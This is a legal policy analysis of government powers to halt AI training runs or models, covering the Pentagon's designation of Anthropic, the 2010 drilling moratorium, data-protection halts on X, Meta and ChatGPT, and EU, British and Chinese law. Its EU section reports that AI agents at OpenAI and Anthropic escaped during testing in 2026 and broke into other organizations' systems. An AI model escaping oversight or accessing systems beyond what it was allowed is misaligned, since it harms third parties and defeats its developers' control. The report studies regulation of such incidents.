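Officials don't always have to give notice before imposing a hold. The Ninth Circuit accepted in *Al Haramain* that a warning could have let the charity move its money before the freeze. That reasoning is even stronger for model weights, which a developer could send abroad within half an hour of a warning. It is much weaker for a training run with 40 days left, unless officials fear that the developer will move the checkpoint. It doesn't apply to chips already in a government warehouse, because they can't disappear while the owner responds.

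In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider the due-process risk of an AI licensing law negligible, but they advise regulators to define a laboratory's entitlement to develop a model and when that entitlement begins. If a law barred anyone from starting a large run without approval, a refusal would take little away from the laboratory. A hold on a run that began lawfully would interfere with something the laboratory already has, so its due-process claim would be stronger.

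### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has tested how closely courts will examine a national security decision against an AI laboratory. The company made the same claims it could make against a hold, although the dispute was about government contracts and nobody ordered Anthropic to stop training models or selling them to the public.

On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. One, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert defense systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply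 Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers risks from "any person". Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, because Congress assigned review of FASCSA designations to that court.

Anthropic won quickly in California. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures challenged in her court in an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. She issued her final ruling, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure.

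The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after the two announcements. The official warned that Anthropic could disable its models during a military operation, but the company showed that it could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The day after the designation became final, the same official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin concluded that the government's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

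On due process, Lin relied partly on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had labeled Hesai a "Chinese military company" without showing that it needed to act urgently. The court held that the Pentagon should first have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing. The court left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected the procedure. Lin instead set Anthropic's designation aside because she found that it also violated the statute.

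The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend Anthropic's FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). FASCSA covers the risk that a supplier will "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could qualify even without a hostile motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court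 asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and that prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards were fair enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly restricts its own product.

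The two courts disagreed partly because of the wording of the statutes, but they also viewed similar facts differently. Lin saw nothing sinister in Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit treated refusals of government requests as evidence that the model might fail in combat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter installed models. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the models and could supply updates.

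The FASCSA designation therefore remains in force. Defense contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere, and Anthropic can still work with other federal agencies, MeriTalk reports. The California ruling includes a permanent injunction, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in that case. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its appeal, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the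 executive.

The California case is less encouraging for a company facing a hold than it looks. Lin relied partly on the APA, which does not apply to export orders. She also had public posts in which the President and Hegseth attacked Anthropic, whereas a private letter about a technical risk would give a court much less evidence of a bad motive.

Even a fast court may rule only after the hold has ended. Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued. If the company had sued over the June export letter on the following Monday and the court had taken as long, the ruling would have come on July 2, a day after Fable returned. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but when the government claims a cyber threat, few would do so before seeing its evidence.

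### The drilling moratorium of 2010

An agency can also lose in court and still keep most of its halt in place. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The moratorium stopped work at 33 exploratory wells in the Gulf of Mexico, although officials had not found the rigs at those wells unsafe. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the industry, sued along with other companies.

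In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium on June 22, less than four weeks after it began. He found it arbitrary under the APA because the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an immediate danger. The department's report had also implied that outside engineers supported the moratorium, when they had only reviewed other safety recommendations.

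On July 12 the Interior Department withdrew the moratorium and issued a new one with a longer explanation. The new moratorium defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of water depth, but it covered mostly the same rigs. It ended on October 12, only about six weeks before the original would have. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order.

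A halt to every training run above a certain size after an accident at one laboratory could have the same weakness as the first moratorium. Officials would have to explain why runs with different safeguards posed the same danger. They could more easily defend a hold on that laboratory, or on others with the same faulty control.

### Compensation for a mistaken hold

A company can seldom recover its losses if the suspicion proves wrong. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but a temporary restriction usually doesn't count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.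 A laboratory that lost three weeks of a training run would have a weak claim.

Courts are even less sympathetic when the government acts for national security. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to compensate a man whose valuable stock options expired while sanctions against Libya prevented him from using them. A takings claim also assumes that the official had authority to act, so a company may get nothing from such a claim if the hold was entirely outside the official's powers.

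The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for some wrongs by its employees, but it generally excludes claims about the detention of goods by customs and other law enforcement officers. An exception covers some damage to property that officers seized for forfeiture, but it wouldn't normally cover a fall in the market price of chips. Judges normally require a private company that obtains a preliminary injunction to deposit money in case the injunction proves wrongful, but the federal rules exempt the government.

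### What an 18-day hold could cost

Suppose officials halt a run on 100,000 chips for 18 days, about as long as Fable was offline, and assume that each chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent. The idle chips would cost

100,000 × 24 × $2.50 = $6,000,000 a day,

or $108 million in total. Rents vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract, and each 50 cents in the hourly price changes the total by $21.6 million. At $2 an hour, the total would be $86.4 million.

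The actual loss could be smaller, because the developer could use the chips to answer customers' requests or train another model. It could be much larger if the finished model reaches the market late. For a model that would earn $10 billion a year, 18 days of lost sales would come to about $493 million. Some customers would buy later, but others would go to a competitor. The sum also leaves out engineers' salaries and the effect on investors.

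The $108 million hold is worth its cost if it has at least a 1.08 percent chance of preventing a cyberattack that would use the model and cause $10 billion in damage. That chance depends on whether the suspicion is right and whether the hold comes in time. If the chance that the suspicion is right is 5 percent, and the chance that the hold comes in time is 50 percent, the hold prevents an expected $250 million in damage. If somebody has probably copied the weights already, and the chance of being in time is only 10 percent, the expected benefit falls to $50 million, less than half the cost of the idle chips.

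These probabilities are guesses, and officials will rarely have better ones on the first day. A short hold is easier to justify because a three-day hold would cost only $18 million under the same assumptions and may be long enough to check a tip.

Perez uses an escalator to illustrate the two possible mistakes, failing to stop something harmful and stopping something harmless. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. But pressing the button for no reason can make other riders fall. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified, and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Missed stops therefore seem common when AI causes harm. But he looked only at harmful incidents, so his data can't be used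 to estimate how often a stop would have interrupted something harmless.

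## Has any regulator halted AI training during an inquiry?

Data-protection authorities have halted AI training in at least two countries, but only training on certain personal data. In the summer of 2024, Ireland's regulator went to court to stop X (formerly Twitter) from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts, and Brazil's regulator ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to stop training on Brazilians' data. Both authorities acted because the companies had apparently not given people a fair chance to object, not because they were worried about what the finished models could do.

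Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis to process information about identifiable people. AI developers usually claim a "legitimate interest", which does not require consent, but they must weigh that interest against people's rights and let people object. Training on someone's posts counts as processing, so a regulator that can suspend processing can also suspend that training. Brazil's data-protection law works similarly.

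### Ireland: X and Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is X's lead regulator in the EU because X's European subsidiary is in Dublin. X told the DPC about its plans for Grok in 2023 and later identified safeguards that should be in place before training began, including an opt-out for users. In July 2024 the DPC learned that X had started training without them, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The DPC asked X to stop immediately, and X declined. X also refused to postpone the next version of Grok, according to The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024).

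A month earlier, the DPC had asked Meta to pause its plans to train on European users' posts, and Meta agreed. With X, the DPC had to go to court, and it used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act for the first time. Section 134 applies when the DPC considers that there is "an urgent need to act" to protect people's rights, according to the text in the Law Reform Commission's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018). The High Court can then suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing for a set period or until a specified event. If even a short wait is too long, the DPC can apply without telling the company, on the basis of a sworn statement, and the judge can issue an interim order for up to seven working days.

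The DPC chose to give X notice. The case first came before Justice Leonie Reynolds on August 6, and she heard both sides two days later. X wanted more time because the issues were complex, but according to The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*, the judge would not adjourn without an undertaking, a formal promise to the court that a company can be held in contempt for breaking. X promised to stop using the disputed data at 10:30 the next morning.

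X stopped three days after the case reached the court, and within about six weeks of the DPC's discovery. But the training had started on May 7, so it had already gone on for three months. Pinsent Masons notes that consumer organizations had also complained and asked for interim orders before the DPC sued.

The judge did not have to decide whether the training was illegal. X had admitted that it introduced its special opt-out only in mid-July and that a "technical mistake" kept it from some users even then. The judge found the matter urgent because X seemed to accept that the safeguards were necessary but had started training without them, according to her remarks published by the Data Protection Commission (2024).

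The undertaking covered only European users' public posts that X had processed between May 7 and August 1, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), and left X free to train on other data. The DPC had asked for a much broader order against using X users' personal data to develop, train or refine any AI system. X called this "draconian" and said it might be unable to run the platform in Europe, presumably because machine learning also selects and filters what users see. X told the court it had used less than 0.001 percent of European users' public posts. The undertaking also did not cover Grok itself. xAI, which develops the chatbot, released Grok-2 on August 13, five days after the hearing.

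On September 4, X made the promise permanent and the judge struck out the case. According to The Journal (2024), X's lawyer said the company had already deleted the data, and the court required nothing further. The Data Protection Commission also records the deletion. The evidence given in court was the company's own statement, as with Everalbum's deleted models in the United States.

### Brazil: Meta's new privacy policy

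Meta changed its Brazilian privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on users' public posts from June 26, 2024. On July 2, six days later, Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop. A formal notice about the training from the consumer group Idec (2024) is dated June 26, and Lima and Augustini, in *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, credit the group's request to the ANPD with prompting the suspension. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* instead describes an inspection that the ANPD opened on its own initiative.

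The ANPD could act without a court order. Its 2021 inspection regulation provides for "preventive measures". Sabbat (2024), an ANPD director, cites Article 32(1) of that regulation in *Voto nº 9/2024/DIR-AS/CD*, which concerns a TikTok feed for people without accounts. Brazil's general law on administrative procedure also lets an authority facing an imminent risk take precautionary measures before hearing the other side, as long as it gives reasons.

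In Meta's case, the authority found an "imminent risk of serious and irreparable or difficult-to-repair damage" to people's fundamental rights, as translated in BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil*. It did not need to prove a violation first. Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024), a statement praising the decision, quotes director Miriam Wimmer as citing "strong indications" against the company's processing.

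Those indications were fairly specific. People had posted for friends and family, often long before the policy changed, and could not have expected Meta to train a model on their posts. Photographs and messages can reveal a person's religion, politics or sex life, and Brazilian law protects such information more strictly than other personal data. Meta had told Europeans about its plans by email and in the app, but Brazilians had to find the new policy themselves and then go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Meta also had not explained how the training served children's interests, as the law requires when a company uses their data.

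The order suspended the part of the policy that dealt with training, and all processing for that purpose in every Meta product. According to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024), it also protected people who use none of them, such as somebody who appears in a friend's photograph. The penalty for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* records. That was about $8,800. If Meta had ignored the order for the 59 days it lasted, it would have owed

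59 × $8,800 = $519,200,

which the company earned in less than two minutes in 2024. The daily fine can hardly explain why Meta complied. It had 102 million active Facebook users in Brazil to think of, and the inspection could still end in fines of up to 50 million reais for each violation.

Meta had five working days to certify that it had stopped. It asked the ANPD to lift the order or extend the deadline. On July 10 the ANPD refused to lift it, because Meta had promised safeguards without giving dates or showing that they worked. But it accepted that confirming a complete stop in time was "technically unfeasible" and allowed another five working days. Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* also records the extension. Evidently a large company needs time to stop using one country's data in its systems and to prove that it has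 stopped. Later that month Meta withdrew its generative AI features in Brazil, which the order had not required.

The authority lifted the general suspension on August 30, but it kept the ban in place for the data of people under 18 and continued its inspection. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before the training began, make it easier for users and non-users to opt out, and replace identifying details with codes during the first stage of training. Digital Policy Alert also lists clearer notices and banners among Meta's commitments. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the decisions did not resolve whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' data before July 2, or what would happen to that data if it had.

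Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute of Technology and Society, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, told Fortune (2024) that the order would probably make other companies less open about their data. He has a point, because the ANPD acted on a published policy, and a regulator can't respond to training it doesn't know about. Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch supported the order because people had already used AI image tools trained on Brazilian children's photographs to make fake nudes. A halt after a full investigation would have come too late for those children.

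### Italy: a service goes offline

The best-known order of this kind stopped a service, not a training run. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets a regulator impose a temporary ban itself. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages and had shown no legal basis for training on people's data.

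OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. This kept new Italian conversations out of its systems but did not remove information about Italians from models it had already trained. People elsewhere kept using those models. On April 11 the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, including better information, a right to object to training and an age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after four weeks.

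The inquiry continued long after the halt ended. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. By then the halt had been over for almost three years, so a company that eventually wins in court may gain little from the victory.

In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that claimed it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had no office in Italy, and the Garante had no way to stop it from training models in China.

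### Attempts since 2025

Regulators and courts have since been more reluctant to stop training, largely because the law has become clearer. On the day X settled, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an opinion on AI models. In December 2024 the board adopted an opinion in which it accepted that a legitimate interest can justify training on personal data if the developer meets certain conditions.

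Meta announced in April 2025 that it would begin training on European adults' public posts on May 27. The DPC let the plan go ahead after obtaining further changes, but asked Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked. A consumer organization in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction, which the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused on May 23. After the brief examination usual in urgent cases, the court concluded that Meta probably had a legitimate interest and that users had adequate ways to keep their posts out.

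Hamburg's regulator had meanwhile begun its own emergency procedure under Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national authority that is not the lead regulator act on its own territory for up to three months. Hamburg dropped the procedure within days of the Cologne ruling because it preferred a common European approach. In August a court in Schleswig also rejected a Dutch foundation's application, mainly because the foundation had waited too long to claim urgency.

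Grok is again under investigation, but neither of the DPC's two inquiries began with an order to stop training. The first, opened in April 2025, is a full inquiry into whether X lawfully used European posts to train Grok. The DPC opened the second in February 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children. In Brazil, the ANPD identified two sources of risk in a 2026 technical note on Grok: the personal data in the training material and the chatbot's ability to imitate real people's faces and voices. Halting further training would not remove the second risk, because it comes from a finished model.

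A regulator that waits for an inquiry to end risks further delay before its order takes effect. After an investigation of several years, the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to stop giving staff in China remote access to Europeans' data. The order was to take effect after six months. The High Court then suspended it while TikTok appealed, according to Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*. By contrast, X's promise in August 2024, made before any finding, took effect the next morning.

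### What happens to the model

A data order may send a training run back to an earlier checkpoint, but the run can usually continue without the disputed data. These laws don't cover a laboratory that trains only on computer code and artificial exercises containing no personal data, even if its model becomes very good at breaking into networks. If the training data does include personal data, the regulator still has to base its order on harm to the people whose data is used.

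A model that a company has already trained normally stays in use. Under the European Data Protection Board's opinion, however, a regulator may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete part of the dataset. If that is not enough, the regulator may order it to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. No European regulator is publicly known to have issued such an order for a large language model.

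Other authorities have ordered deletion for smaller systems. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms it had built with data collected unlawfully from children. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers' reliability, because Alipay had built it from the data of another company's customers without their consent. Both cases involved systems with a narrow purpose and a single source of improperly used data. A frontier model may contain traces of billions of documents, and a regulator would struggle to justify destroying it on the grounds that some of them were posts X should not have used.

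ANPD's *Despacho Decisório 27*, a 2026 order about adolescents' data in a company's databases, covers copies held by third parties better than the earlier cases did. The company must list everyone with whom it shared the data and prove that it told them to delete it. ANPD can demand an outside audit if the company's documents are not convincing. The daily fine is 137,081 reais, nearly three times the one Meta faced. An order to delete a model checkpoint could use the same terms.

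Officials who want to halt a training run for safety reasons can learn most from how these authorities began and ended their halts. Meta knew from July 10 that it needed dated commitments and evidence to resume, while Anthropic had no published standard to meet when it lost its export permission in June 2026. In Ireland the judge acted on X's failure to follow its own safeguards, which was much easier to establish than harm to users. A California laboratory that trained past the limit in its own safety framework would be in much the same position as X if California had a law like Ireland's section 134. The judge there would have a harder job, though, because it takes an expert to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold for hacking ability, whereas anyone can check when an opt-out form appeared.

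## What can the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea halt?

Officials in the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea can hold a shipment of chips if their export or customs rules cover it. AI laws in the EU, China and South Korea also let officials tell a company to stop offering a model or service. None of the four has a law that clearly lets officials halt a training run because the finished model may be dangerous. European privacy regulators can stop training only on particular personal data, as Ireland's did with X.

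### From an information request to a recall

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these rules, and its AI Office does the daily work.

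The EU began enforcing the AI Act's rules for AI models on August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). PPC Land reports that enforcement begins in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice". If talks don't settle a question, *Article 91* of the act lets it demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model, either itself or through independent experts. Under the procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for the model's weights and every kind of access the developer's own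 employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

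Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would let the Commission ask for a withdrawal on the first day of an inquiry. A developer would reply that the harshest measure can't require less evidence than a milder one, and the EU's general principle of proportionality would support that argument.

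### An interim order

Under Article 5(3) of its procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Article 93 doesn't mention such orders. The Commission must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The rules entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

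This power to issue interim orders is the closest thing to a hold in the EU's AI law, but it may not survive a court challenge. The AI Act required the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines but did not mention interim orders. A developer could argue that the Commission can't use procedural rules to give itself a power that the legislature left out, especially since the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, explicitly gives the Commission interim powers. The Commission could answer that the power to have a model withdrawn includes the smaller power to have it withdrawn temporarily.

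The clause also sets no maximum duration for an interim order. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the reasons for a fine, so the Commission might have to repeat the order as a request under Article 93 before it could fine a developer for ignoring it. The Commission has not announced any interim order under the clause.

### Models still in training

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, concludes that both a model's main training and the later stages that improve it are outside the act until the developer first deploys the model.

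The Commission's guidelines partly support the opposite reading. They treat the start of the large pre-training run as the beginning of a model's lifecycle, and developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the systemic-risk threshold or they expect it to, PPC Land reports. The act's *Recital 97*, in its explanatory preamble, also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it repeats the exclusion for research and development.

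The two positions are easier to reconcile on a developer's duties than on a halt. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe may have to assess its risks during training, and the Commission can check that work later, but it can't stop the training on that basis. If the Commission learned on day 20 of a 60-day run that a California laboratory had ignored a serious risk, it could ask questions and perhaps forbid the model's release in Europe, but the laboratory could still finish the run and sell the model everywhere else.

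The question became urgent in summer 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during testing and broke into other organizations' systems. Because the agents were being tested, the companies can argue that the act did not apply. A Commission official said that the EU would not apply its rules during testing, but that the act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this.

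Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests under real-world conditions. But the act describes such tests as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so an agent's escape onto the internet is not one, even though it happens in the real world. The Commission also has to explain how a company "placed on the market" a model that it had not supplied to anyone. Its interpretation makes sense as policy, because an escaped model can do as much damage as a released one, but the wording favors the developers. The guidelines state that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

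### What the Commission has done so far

In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission requested information and threatened further action. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set of requests, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

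On September 11, after the incidents at OpenAI, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. In October the AI Office turned to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews described this as the first test of enforcement in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

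The Commission sent both companies further questions on November 6. It asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A regulator in that position would often learn of an incident too late to halt anything.

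Punto Informatico described the October questions as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still called investigations a possible next step. As of December 4, Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face investigations, according to ΚΥΠΕ's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), a Cypriot news agency report that cites Bloomberg. The Commission has not publicly found an infringement or asked any developer to withdraw a model.

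OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories promise to withhold or withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but Perez notes that each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are unacceptable.

### Suspending an export from Europe

The EU's main law on exports of chips and technology is the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021; the AI Act doesn't regulate exports. The regulation covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. National authorities grant the licenses. Exporters must show customs any required license, and officers can refuse to let a listed item leave without one.

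The regulation's hold, in Article 21, applies to exports that already have a license. A member state can suspend one if it suspects that the licensing authority lacked relevant information, or that circumstances have changed materially since the license was granted. Suppose a Dutch company has a Dutch license to send listed computing equipment to Singapore through Frankfurt airport, and German officials receive evidence that the real buyer is a weapons laboratory. They can stop the equipment, but must consult the Dutch authority at once. The authority has 10 working days to reply, or 30 in exceptional circumstances. If it upholds the license or doesn't reply in time, Germany must release the equipment immediately.

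The longest suspension is therefore about six weeks, whereas US export rules set no time limit on a detention. Although German officials had the suspicion, the Dutch authority decides the outcome. This protects exporters from a country that wants to obstruct a neighbor's trade. But the suspension could end before investigators have traced a buyer through several front companies, unless the Dutch suspend or revoke their license first.

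The regulation's list of controlled items includes some advanced computing equipment but has no entry for model weights. Sending software or technology abroad electronically counts as an export, so an authority can require a license for an unlisted file under Article 4 by informing the exporter that it may be intended for certain uses. These include weapons of mass destruction and, for countries under an arms embargo, military use. An American "is informed" letter has a similar effect.

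EU leaders announced an arms embargo against China in a political declaration in 1989, but the regulation refers to embargoes imposed by formal decisions. An authority that suspects that a Chinese customer is military may therefore have to rely on Article 9, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used national controls of this kind in 2023 to require licenses for some advanced chipmaking machines.

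### Britain

British customs officers can detain goods that are liable to forfeiture, including goods that someone tries to export without a required license. Their powers come mainly from the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979. In a 2014 case about alcohol on which importers might not have paid duty, the UK Supreme Court accepted that officers could keep goods for a reasonable time while they made inquiries. The same reasoning should apply to a chip shipment with doubtful paperwork.

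The British government can also require a license for unlisted goods, software or technology by telling the exporter that they may be for a military user in certain countries. It added China to the list of those countries in 2022, so it doesn't have the EU's difficulty with the 1989 embargo.

Britain can issue interim orders while it reviews sales of technology and companies. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister can "call in" a transaction for review if they reasonably suspect that it may endanger national security. During the review, section 25 lets the minister forbid steps that would undermine it, such as completing the sale or handing over confidential information. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The first stage of a review lasts up to 30 working days and the second up to 45 more, about 15 weeks in total, and the parties can agree to extend it.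 Breaking an interim order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

The act covers assets as well as companies, and lists software, algorithms, source code and trade secrets as examples. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. That was a final order made after a review, but it shows that the act can be used to block a transfer of knowledge alone. If a British laboratory agreed to license its weights to a foreign company, a minister could call in the deal and forbid the laboratory to send the weights during the review.

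That power is legally better suited to model weights than most American powers, because Parliament expressly allowed temporary orders over intangible technology. But it applies only when someone acquires the technology or control over it. If a laboratory trains a dangerous model for its own use, the minister has no acquisition to call in.

As introduced in November 2025, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate large data centers as essential services. It would also let a minister give regulated companies national security directions when their networks are compromised or under threat. That power might support an order to disconnect a system that was attacking other computers, but it would be a weak basis for stopping a training run on a network that was working properly.

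Members of Parliament have tried to amend the bill to include an express power to shut down AI systems or data centers. No such power was in force in July 2026, when Perez counted Britain among the countries without a binding AI statute. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement and can't order a model to be taken offline.

In a grave emergency, British ministers could make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to prohibit specified activities. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, the need must be urgent, and existing laws must be inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers could probably use this power to halt a training run during an AI-driven attack on the power supply, but probably not on suspicion alone.

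### China

China has more published powers to suspend AI services than Britain, and its officials also halt activities without publishing an order. The basic rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and correct the problem, for example by further training. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

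Separate Chinese rules on AI systems that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can require the provider to suspend new registrations, or order the whole service to stop if the provider refuses to correct the problem. Perez observes that China built its AI rules to control information and that none of them covers how to interrupt a running model.

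The 2023 measures also exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, which leaves the same gap as in the EU. To halt training by an exempt organization, officials would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data security, or tell it to stop. A Chinese company has little chance of resisting such an instruction in court.

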